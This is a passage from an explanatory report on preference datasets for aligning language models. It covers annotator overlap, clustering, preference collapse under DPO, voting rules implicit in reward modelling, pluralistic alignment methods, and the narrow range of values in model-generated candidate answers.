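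| Simulated data | Accuracy: judgments needed | Accuracy: people per item | Total variation: judgments needed | Total variation: people per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES safety judgments | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive comments, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

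Extra annotators usually don't help with accuracy because taking the majority answer hides the difference between the models. With many answers per item, model B's most common answer usually matches the humans' despite the noise, so B catches up with A. Total variation still reflects the noise, and more clearly when more people have judged each item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from this work that a benchmark needs more items to match a majority and more people to capture the range of opinion.

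The very high numbers in the table call for some caution. With 1,000 judgments and 120 people per item, the toxicity test covers only about eight comments. In the last row, 240 of the 250 judgments must be of a single tweet. This works in the simulation because its tweets about job changes all have nearly the same mix of labels, so one can represent the rest. Real prompts are more varied. The simulated models also give K answers to each item, so part of the benefit may come from sampling the models more often, which is much cheaper than hiring people. Pandita, Korn and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, and for total variation these were narrowest with one to eight people per item. Adding people made the measured gap between the models larger and easier to detect, but using fewer items made its size less certain.

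An earlier simulation by the same group, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also found that the best balance between people and items depends on the score. When the score was the average error of numerical ratings, adding people helped more than adding items, and a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 people per item. Adding items helped more when the score counted the items on which each model came closer to the human ratings.

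Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, found that spreading labels across many utterances gave better predictions than concentrating them on fewer. They used three collections of conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each utterance. They predicted all three labels for the next utterance from some of the labels for the current one. With an average of one label per utterance, for example, they compared revealing one label for every utterance with revealing all three for a third of the utterances and none for the rest. Spreading the labels was better in all 15 comparisons, and the advantage was statistically significant in 14.

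They also measured how much each label helps predict another person's label for the same utterance. In the IEMOCAP collection, one label raised the probability the model gave to the other person's actual label by about 79% on average, and a second raised it by a further 25%. In all three collections, the second label reduced the prediction error by less than two-fifths as much as the first.

This is good evidence that the first judgment on an item is more useful than the second, at least for emotions, but weaker evidence against overlap. The concentrated design left many utterances unlabeled, and its score included predictions for them. No item in these comparisons had more than three labels, so the experiment couldn't show what a tenth or hundredth label would add. Wen and colleagues say their result is not a universal rule.

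These studies mostly disagree because they measure different things. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by their average quality, which is like estimating the overall average in the 30,000-judgment example. Total variation measures how closely a model reproduces the spread of opinion on each item, so a developer needs a good estimate of that spread to use it. Wen and colleagues wanted reasonable predictions for as many utterances as possible. A developer who wants one broadly acceptable model should therefore favor more prompts, and one who wants a model to reproduce the distribution of views needs more people per prompt. Methods that combine conflicting judgments about the same answers also need overlap.

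None of these studies trained a language model on preference comparisons, so their exact numbers may not carry over to preference datasets.

### Why 67 comparisons are not 67 opinions

The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. Someone who prefers religious replies to one prompt will probably prefer them to others, so each further comparison reveals less about the population than a comparison by a new person would. Statisticians call this clustering, and they measure the loss of precision with the design effect:

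design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per person, and ρ measures how much more alike one person's judgments are than judgments from different people. ρ is 0 when they are no more alike, and 1 when each person always makes the same choice.

The value of ρ depends on the question, but 0.05 is a plausible assumption for a mixture of topics. The design effect for 67 comparisons by one person is then 1 + 66 × 0.05 = 4.3, so they provide about as much information about the population's average as one comparison from each of 16 people. If every Community Alignment annotator had made 67 comparisons, the dataset's 233,319 comparisons would be equivalent to about 54,000 independent ones. The true figure is probably lower because some people made far more comparisons than others, and weighting the annotators to match a population would reduce it further.

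These results are sensitive to ρ. If ρ is 0.01, 67 comparisons are equivalent to about 40 independent ones, and if it is 0.2, they are equivalent to fewer than 5. A ρ of 0.2 might suit a set of prompts all about religion, and 0.01 might suit a mixture of recipes, travel plans and job applications.

There is also a limit to how much one person can contribute. With ρ at 0.05, even an unlimited number of comparisons from one annotator would be worth no more than 20 independent ones. Doubling an annotator's comparisons from 67 to 134 raises their worth only from about 16 to 17.5, whereas recruiting twice as many people doubles the total. PRISM's median annotator made 19 comparisons, which are worth 10 independent ones. Community Alignment's median annotator made three and a half times as many, but these provide only about one and a half times as much information about the population's average.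 The extra comparisons are more valuable for personalization.

Clustering also weakens the argument for having one annotator per prompt. Suppose 448 people make the 30,000 judgments in the earlier example, about 67 each, and ρ is 0.05. The standard error of the overall average rises from 0.29 to 0.60 points with one person per prompt, and from 0.45 to 0.69 with ten. The small number of people now causes most of the error in both designs, so overlap adds relatively little to it. Having 100 people judge each of 300 prompts is still clearly worse, at 1.3 points.

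Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested what happens when researchers ignore clustering. They created thousands of artificial datasets by resampling real ones, including the 350 conversations from DICES that all of its annotators had judged. In one version, they drew new annotators for each conversation, which treats all judgments as independent. In the other, they drew one set of annotators and used their judgments on every conversation, so a strict person stayed strict throughout.

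As in the earlier simulations, the test was whether the data could show that a noisy model was worse than an ideal one. Treating the judgments as independent made the evidence look too strong. With 5,000 judgments and accuracy as the score, this gave a p-value of 0.019, compared with 0.045 when the researchers accounted for clustering. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.) When they scored the models on their whole mix of answers, the best number of people per conversation rose from 40 to 100, the highest number they tried.

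In the DICES simulation that accounted for clustering, the same people judged every conversation, so adding people per conversation also increased the total number of people. The result is a good reason to recruit more annotators, but it doesn't show that they all need to judge the same conversations.

The researchers also used a collection of toxic comments that annotators had judged in batches of 20. When the score was based on the whole mix of answers, keeping the batches together raised the best number of people per comment from 9 to 20. For accuracy, one person per comment was still best, but the number of judgments needed rose from 500 to 2,500.

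Anyone who uses a preference dataset can apply the same remedy. They can estimate the uncertainty of a result by repeatedly drawing annotators at random, keeping all of each person's comparisons, and seeing how much the result changes. This requires disaggregated data.

### How many different questions overlap in Community Alignment?

The prompts in a dataset can also be less independent than they appear. Community Alignment's 2,582 overlapping prompts include repeats, because they come from only 1,146 English prompts, which a language model generated, and their translations into four other languages. If the total counts each language version separately, a question can appear up to five times, so there are between 517 (2,582 divided by 5, rounded up) and 1,146 different questions. The minimum could be lower, because Zhang and colleagues also describe the 2,582 as "prompt-response sets", and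 the total may count a prompt more than once if it appeared with different sets of candidate answers.

This matters little for an analysis of one country, because ten French people still judged the same French prompt and answers. It matters more for results that combine all the languages, because a question that divides people in Italy may well divide them in Brazil too. Five versions of it therefore provide less information than five unrelated questions. With a variance of 0.04 between prompts, the part of the standard error that comes from the choice of prompts is about 0.4 points for 2,582 separate questions, 0.6 for 1,146 and 0.9 for 517.

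Combining the versions of a question could raise the number of people who judged it from 10 to 50. A 60–40 split would then be compatible with true support from about 46% to 72%. But combining them only makes sense if the annotators in every country saw translations of the same candidate answers. Even then, the result would describe a mixture of the five countries, weighted by how many annotators from each happened to take part.

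The 2,582 prompts have at least ten judgments each, so they account for at least 25,820 comparisons, or 11% of the dataset. Many of the other comparisons are between responses to messages that annotators wrote themselves. Community Alignment is therefore a mixed design, but its two parts use different kinds of prompts. People may disagree much more about the personal subjects they raised themselves than about the everyday tasks in the fixed prompts, and we can't measure the difference from the overlapping prompts.

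## What happens to disagreement when judgments become a reward?

Suppose a developer recruits a perfectly balanced sample, shows everyone the same two replies to the grieving user, and keeps every judgment. If 60% of people prefer the religious reply and 40% the secular one, a model trained on this data can still give the religious reply almost every time.

### How a 60% majority becomes 98% of the answers

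Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60–40 split puts the religious reply ln 1.5, or about 0.405 points, ahead. Rearranging the DPO equation for two answers shows what this gap does to the trained model:

p(A) / p(B) = q(A) / q(B) × exp((rA − rB) / β)

As before, q and p are an answer's probabilities before and after training, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If both replies are equally likely at the start and β is 0.1, the ratio is exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, so the trained model gives the religious reply about 98% of the time. This holds for both DPO and training with a separate reward model.

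The table shows how often the trained model gives the majority's answer if both answers start out equally likely.

| Share of people preferring the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

Without any penalty, the best strategy is to give the majority's answer every time, even if the split is 51–49. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it "preference collapse" when training all but erases a minority's preferences, and they stress that this can happen even with a perfect reward model. A reward gap of 0.405 represents the 60–40 split exactly, and the distortion arises only when the language model is trained to maximise the score. Recruiting more annotators, or balancing them better, would only make the estimate of that gap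 more accurate.

Setting β to 1 works here only because the two replies started out equally likely. If the starting model gave the religious reply 90% of the time, the trained model would give it 93% of the time. If it started at 10%, it would end at 14%, even though most people prefer that reply. The starting model's tendencies come from the texts it was trained on earlier, so they reflect the people who wrote those texts more than the people in the sample. Stopping the training early doesn't remove the bias either, because the model is still moving toward a skewed target.

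Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers. At the optimum, p(A)/p(B) = exp(rA − rB), which reproduces the 60–40 split whatever the starting model. The bonus would also favour gibberish if it applied to every possible string of words, so they restrict it to text that resembles natural language. They tested the method on two small models and measured the distance between each model's probabilities and those implied by the reward model, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 1.16 with standard training and 0.68 with their method for one model, and 2.23 and 1.57 for the other. Because this measure uses the reward model as its reference rather than people, a method could score well while copying the reward model's mistakes.

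These calculations assume that training reaches its optimum and that only two replies are possible, so real models won't match the percentages exactly. But Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models often gave more than 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion.

### How pooled training counts votes

With three or more answers, the majority's favourite doesn't always win. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when developers pool comparisons from people who disagree, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. If everyone compares every pair of answers, an answer's Borda count is the number of comparisons it wins.

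This happens because training adjusts each score until the answer's total predicted wins equal its actual wins, so an answer with more wins gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Suppose 100 people compare three replies to the grieving user. Reply A is religious, B mentions faith as one of several possible sources of strength, and C is secular. Of the 100 people, 51 rank them A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A.

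| Comparison | Wins for the first reply | Wins for the second reply |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51 | 49 |
| A against C | 51 | 49 |
| B against C | 100 | 0 |

A beats both of the others head to head but has only 102 wins in total, compared with 149 for B and 49 for C. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.71 points above A, so the reward model predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, when only 49% do. This error occurs because the reward model scores all three on a single scale, and those scores must also fit everyone's preference for B over C.

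B is arguably the better choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 49 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count rewards broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, which critics say favours bland answers. The developer has adopted a voting rule, probably without meaning to. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that designers do this even when they intend to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

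The result also depends on which answers people compare. If the developer had never generated C, A would have won by 51 to 49. Including C gives B another 100 wins, because everyone prefers B to C. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that these near-duplicates can also change the scores. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but the developer then has to decide what counts as similar.

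A small change in how the developer stores the data can reverse the outcome. If the dataset keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so training favours A, the last choice of 49 people. Ranking options by the number of contests they win is the Copeland rule from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences.

Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If 48 of A's 51 supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from 149 to 101, and A would win with 102. They would need to know other people's views and coordinate a lot, so this is a greater risk with an organised campaign than with ordinary paid annotators.

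Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so they can't set each answer's score freely. This can cause a more basic failure. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second.

### Strength of preference

Comparisons show which answer people prefer but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This spares most users a minor annoyance but could deprive poorer students of information they need to afford college.

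For example, suppose that 80% of students lose 1 point of satisfaction when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points, yet 80% of the comparisons go against it. A balanced sample doesn't fix this if 80% of students really are well off. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings can be dangerous, since some people feel strongly about harmful things.

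*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that comparisons don't let annotators separate what they want for themselves from what they think is good for the public. A well-off student might skip the paragraph about grants but still want the chatbot to include it for others.

### Alternatives to a single pooled score

One alternative is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version of the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, each answer has an average score μ and a spread σ:

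P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. In the 51–49 example, this model can nearly fit all three comparisons by giving A a very large spread. A's average is then slightly above B's, but its low end is far worse. A developer who wants to avoid answers that some people strongly dislike can train on the low end instead of the average.

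The researchers tested this on Anthropic's HH data by mixing the comparisons about helpfulness with those about harmlessness, without telling the reward model which were which. The answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the mixture. This drop revealed that the mixed comparisons followed conflicting standards. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply to a safe one 25% of the time. A second version of the researchers' method, using the low end of its scores, did so 13% of the time, with accuracy in judging helpfulness falling only from 68% to 66%.

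That is a good result for conflicting instructions, but the experiment did not test conflicts between people's values. A large spread could also come from careless annotators or people without a real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should distinguish people who have no preference from people whose preferences differ before choosing how to handle disagreement.

The spread is also hard to estimate from comparisons, because doubling every μ and every σ leaves all the predictions unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this with rough labels, such as good, normal or bad, for individual answers. Existing preference datasets mostly lack such labels, so the researchers used other models to generate them.

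Another approach protects the group that a model serves worst. Suppose a religious reply is worth 10 points to devout users, who make up 60% of the population, and 3 points to everyone else, while a mixed reply is worth 6 points to each group. The religious reply has the higher average, at 7.2 points, but the mixed reply gives the worse-off group 6 points instead of 3. This approach requires scores that mean the same thing for both groups, and comparisons between replies don't provide them. Adding 5 points to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group looks worse off.

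*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) avoids this problem by setting a weaker condition, that a model can't be improved for one group without making it worse for another. In the 51–49 example, this rules out C, because everyone prefers B to C, but it doesn't decide between A and B.

To protect people who fare badly, developers also need more than one anonymous comparison per person, because a single comparison from each can't distinguish indifference from strong but opposing views. Two related comparisons per person help, because a committed person's choices would tend to reflect the same view, while an indifferent person's would be unrelated. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference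 Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for asking people about three answers at once instead of two. Community Alignment suits this kind of analysis because its annotators chose among four answers and an identifier links each person's choices.

Human judgments for the worst-served people are expensive, but a developer may not need many. Ding and colleagues used human labels for only 20% of comparisons, directing them to a priority group and to poorly represented people. The trained models achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that would have come from replacing every AI-generated label with a true one.

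Developers can also choose a different voting rule. A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat the lottery on average. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the lottery gives each answer a one-in-three chance. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to whole language models by training a model to do well against the strongest opponent.

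Nash learning has the best possible guarantee for average satisfaction when each person contributes one anonymous comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that it achieves at least about 2/η of the highest possible average satisfaction when η is large, where η measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. Ordinary reward training without a penalty can fall to 1/η or lower. But a good average doesn't protect minorities. In the 51–49 example, A beats every other answer, so the lottery always picks A and 49 people get their last choice.

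The remaining option is to train several models. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a compact description of each user from a few of their comparisons and adapt the reward to it. Halpern and some of his co-authors have developed a small set of reward models that together reproduce the observed split, without sorting annotators into groups first. For a 60–40 split, three of five models might score the religious reply higher. The developer can then show users several replies, match each user with a model, or pick a model at random. But personalization can reinforce what people already believe.

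| Approach | Reply in the 51–49 example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | B | Anonymous comparisons |
| Majority label for each pair | A | Several judgments of each pair |
| Distribution of scores, using the low end | B | Anonymous comparisons, preferably with quality labels |
| Worst-off group | B, going by ranks alone | Each person's group, or several linked comparisons per person, plus a shared scale |
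| Maximal lottery | A | The share of people who prefer each answer to each other answer |
| Separate models | A for 51 people, B for 49 | Several linked comparisons per person, or each person's group |

According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, developers had not applied methods from social choice theory or pluralistic alignment to broadly available models by June 2026.

### Does keeping disagreement make a better model?

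In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of handling disagreement on real data. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 prompt-answer pairs. All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone empathetic or someone who believes in patriarchy.

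Each participant rated five pairs on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. On average, about three people rated each pair, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as different.

Some groups gave systematically different ratings. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. They also report that Black participants rated answers 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did, and that conservatives rated them 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages are differences in odds, so the gaps are smaller than they sound. If half of women agree that an answer is toxic, about 45% of men would. If half of white participants consider an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would.

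People within each group also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 for both men and women. A separate model for each group would therefore still have to combine conflicting judgments.

The researchers used DPO to train seven small models on different versions of the data, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference. The table shows the average reduction in toxicity compared with the untrained models. The number of labels for full consensus is estimated from the overall rate of disagreement.

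| Handling of disagreement | Labels kept | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only pairs with full consensus | About 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that suppressing it weakens training. But requiring full consensus discards about 85% of the pairs, so its poor result may be due largely to a lack of data. They acknowledge that the requirement leaves fewer examples but don't report a comparison with an equally small random selection of the other data, which would separate the two explanations.

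Averaging is also a problem for their interpretation, because it did almost as well as keeping every rating even though it hides disagreement. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3. Averaging and keeping every rating both use everyone's judgment, which may matter more than preserving the differences. Majority vote often discards information when three people use a five-point scale, because it picks a rating at random if all three differ. This may be why it did little better than using the first person's rating.

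Their finding that five-point ratings reduced toxicity more than yes-or-no ratings (0.242 against 0.198) has a similar problem. They created the yes-or-no version by dropping all neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

Lower toxicity doesn't measure representation, because a model that refused every request would score very well without representing anyone. GPT-4o-mini also applied one standard of toxicity to every answer, although the participants had disagreed about what was toxic. Two experts checked 50 of the scored answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but this doesn't show whether men, women, liberals and conservatives would each be satisfied with the trained models. The researchers would need to show the models' answers to new participants from each group to find out. Their experiment is good evidence that the handling of disagreement changes a model's behaviour,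 but not that keeping all the ratings makes a model more representative.

### When several answers are acceptable

All these methods start from the judgments that annotators were allowed to give. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that asking people to pick one answer can make opinion look more divided, or more settled, than it is. Their opening example is the year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and the wider federation of Malaysia was formed in 1963, so people may reasonably accept either answer. If they have to choose one, the dataset will show that answer as preferred and the other as rejected.

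Twenty Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 prompts about local issues, with three people judging each prompt's answers. Participants marked each answer as acceptable or not, and accepted more than one in 70% of cases. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three people.

The 79% figure doesn't show that participants agreed about which answers were acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two answers with majority support. The 70% figure is more useful because it doesn't depend on agreement between people. It shows that these participants often accepted answers that a forced choice would have recorded as losing. With only 20 participants, the study can't show how common this is in Malaysia, and Chua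 and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Knowing which replies people would accept can change which one a developer should prefer. Suppose the 60 people who chose the religious reply would all accept the secular one too, but only 10 of the 40 who chose the secular reply would accept the religious one. All 100 people would then accept the secular reply and 70 would accept the religious one, yet training on the forced choices would produce the religious reply 98% of the time.

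Acceptability judgments also lose information, since someone may accept two answers and still strongly prefer one. Annotators could instead pick the best answer and then mark any others they would accept. This would record both preference and acceptability, and would take little extra time.

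## Do the prompts and answers on offer let people express their values?

A devout annotator can't choose a religious reply to the grieving user if all four candidate answers are secular, however carefully developers recruit annotators. Language models usually write these answers, so the range of answers depends on how models respond by default. Developers commonly generate each answer separately and rely on chance to make them different. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, and at one, it picks words in proportion to their probabilities. Random choice varies the wording, but four differently worded replies can still express the same values.

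### Two dimensions of values

Zhang and colleagues compared the values in models' answers with those people prefer, using two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, an international survey that began in the 1980s. Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis, a statistical method that combines answers that tend to go together into a few scores. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), the two scores summarise ten indicators, including happiness, trust in other people, national pride and the importance of God.

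One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) associates the traditional end with religion, authority, national pride and absolute moral rules. The other runs from survival values (security, conformity and distrust) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance and participation in public life). In the survey questions listed in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), saying that abortion is never justifiable counts toward the traditional end, and saying that one would not sign a petition counts toward the survival end.

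The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions come from questions about God and abortion, and they might not matter when people ask a chatbot for dinner ideas. Zhang and colleagues therefore first ran a small exploratory study with about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants judged answers to ten prompts, could describe a different answer if none suited them, and wrote their own ideal answers to four more. This let people mention values that the researchers had left out. The two dimensions distinguished people's preferences better than views on gender roles or individualism did, so the researchers gave them priority in the main survey.

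### The survey in five countries

YouGov ran the main survey, in which 15,000 people in the same five countries each judged answers to 20 of 60 everyday prompts. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote four short answers to each prompt. One was the model's default answer, and the researchers chose the other three by hand, usually one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. For 70% of the prompts, the answers varied on one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

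For example, one prompt was "Help me talk to my mom." The traditional answer was to show respect because a parent deserves obedience and gratitude. The secular-rational answer was to treat the conversation as a problem to analyse and solve. In another case, a travel journalist with survival values recommended Singapore and Switzerland for their safety and stability, while one with self-expression values preferred Berlin, Tokyo and New Orleans for their creative energy.

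Some of the labels are less convincing. When a user was too tired to exercise, the answer labelled "traditional" urged them to push through and the one labelled "secular-rational" told them to rest. The choice between these may depend more on someone's attitude to sport than on tradition. For a prompt about the chatbot's capabilities, two answers are labelled "secular-rational" and none is labelled "traditional". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged the answers on grounds other than the intended values.

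Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one, and 0 for a traditional or survival one, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In all five countries, the scores clustered around the balanced point, but many people scored well above or below it on both dimensions. The countries looked very similar, which is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries clearly in the World Values Survey. They suggest that the difference arises because their prompts were everyday and non-political.

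Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, 20 times each at a temperature of one. GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned further toward secular-rational or self-expression values than the balanced answer the participants had seen. On average, nearly all the models leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. Answers in other languages varied more, especially in Hindi. They conclude that the models' English answers match only 41% of people's preferences.

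### What the 41% figure measures

To calculate this figure, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score any model had on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% scored below every model on at least one dimension, meaning they leaned further toward traditional or survival values.

Zhang and colleagues excluded every choice of the default answer from the calculation because that answer usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, which gave that side two of the four options. But participants chose the default answer more often than the 25% expected from random choice: 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The 41% therefore doesn't mean that people dislike 59% of what models write.

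Excluding these choices also leaves few others for scoring each person. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or about seven on each if the split was even. An American who picked the default answer 61% of the time would have made about three other choices per dimension. If everyone had the same tastes and was equally likely to pick any of the three remaining answers, then with three choices per dimension, 63% of people would score at least 0.5 on a given dimension by chance, and 40% would do so on both. If the models' lowest scores were about 0.5, a population with no lasting differences in values would produce almost the same figure that Zhang and colleagues report.

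The models' scores also exaggerate how strongly the models lean. The judge almost always had to place an answer on one side of the balanced one, so a slightly more secular answer counted as much as a militantly secular one. A model with a mild but consistent lean would therefore get an extreme score.

The survey is better evidence that models seldom offer some of the answers people want. When participants passed over the default answer, they chose traditional and survival answers about as often as the opposite kinds, but models rarely wrote traditional or survival answers unless asked to. That is a problem for a preference dataset, whether or not the same people always want traditional answers.

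### Why separately written answers are so similar

Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers and checked how many sets contained at least one answer of each kind. When the models wrote the answers separately, on average 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer. Annotators who wanted a traditional or survival answer had no way to show it when the set didn't include one.

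If a model has the same chance p of giving a traditional answer each time, the chance that at least one of n separate answers is traditional is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With four answers, a coverage of 15% corresponds to a p of about 4%. A developer would need 23 separate answers to reach 60%, far more than anyone could expect an annotator to read. Using four different models doesn't help if each has the same 4% chance. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature didn't reliably widen the range of values in the answers.

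Other research has also found that models give similar answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that models repeat themselves on open-ended prompts and that different models give strikingly similar answers. They call this pattern an "Artificial Hivemind". *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that models' choices in an experiment were much more alike than people's, even when there was no reward for agreeing.

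*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) surveys possible causes and concludes that researchers have most consistently identified post-training, the stage that includes training on human preferences, as the main one. Preference collapse, in which training turns a modest majority into nearly all of a model's answers, could contribute to this. It could also reinforce itself if developers use the resulting model to write candidate answers for their next dataset, because annotators may never see the kind of answer that the earlier training suppressed, and so can't choose it.

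All 21 models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) places a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same two dimensions, but it uses the model's number-only answers to ten survey questions. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the values in models' survey answers often don't match those in their ordinary writing. A developer who plans to use a current model to write candidates should therefore measure its coverage on everyday prompts rather than assume the 15% and 30% figures still apply.

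### Writing the candidate answers together

The models could write traditional answers but rarely did so by default. Zhang and colleagues therefore used negatively-correlated sampling, which generates candidate answers together so that including one answer makes similar ones less likely. Some election rules for choosing a committee work similarly, since a second member with the same supporters as the first adds little representation.

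To do this, the researchers instructed the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." In a second sentence, they told it how to mark the start of each answer. Because the model writes all four answers in a single output, the earlier ones are in its context when it writes the later ones, and it can avoid repeating them.

One of their examples is the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When GPT-4o wrote four separate replies, all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote them together, one reply treated procrastination as a sign the user needed a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested working for just five minutes, and the last said life isn't all about productivity. Researchers can learn much more about an annotator's attitude to work from their choice among the second set.

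The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. This is a large improvement for a one-line instruction that names neither dimension, but nearly half the sets still had no survival answer. Coverage may also be a little lower at the first turn of Community Alignment's conversations, where the model wrote only three of the answers together and the fourth was its default response.

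The model also determines which values count as diverse and how they are expressed. If it writes good secular replies but clumsy religious ones, a devout annotator may choose a secular reply for its quality, and the dataset will again misrepresent what they want. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues told the model not to open with phrases such as "As a X", which would have turned the answers into labelled stereotypes, but they could not guarantee that all four answers would be equally good.

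### Can a model learn from the more varied answers?

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the choice of candidate answers affects what a model can learn. They used three sets of answers to the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations. For the first set, Llama 3.3 70B wrote each answer separately. The second set contained answers that PRISM's 21 original models had written. For the third, Llama wrote the answers to each prompt together.

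GPT-4o then simulated an annotator with completely consistent values. In one version of the data it always chose the most traditional answer, in another the most secular-rational, and so on for all four ends of the two dimensions. If several answers tied, the researchers picked one arbitrarily. This helps explain why similar answers are so harmful. When four answers are equally secular, the label is arbitrary even if the annotator always wants the most traditional one, and a model learns nothing about tradition from training on such labels.

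The researchers adapted two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in four ways. The simplest was putting ten prompts with their chosen answers into the model's instructions. The other three were fine-tuning the model to imitate the chosen answers, fine-tuning followed by DPO, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers scoring better than the model's other answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's on 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means the adapted model's answers were no closer to the desired values than the original's.

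The table gives average win rates across both models and the three methods that involved fine-tuning.

| Values to learn | One model, answers written separately | PRISM's 21 models | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Traditional | 52% | 56% | 78% |
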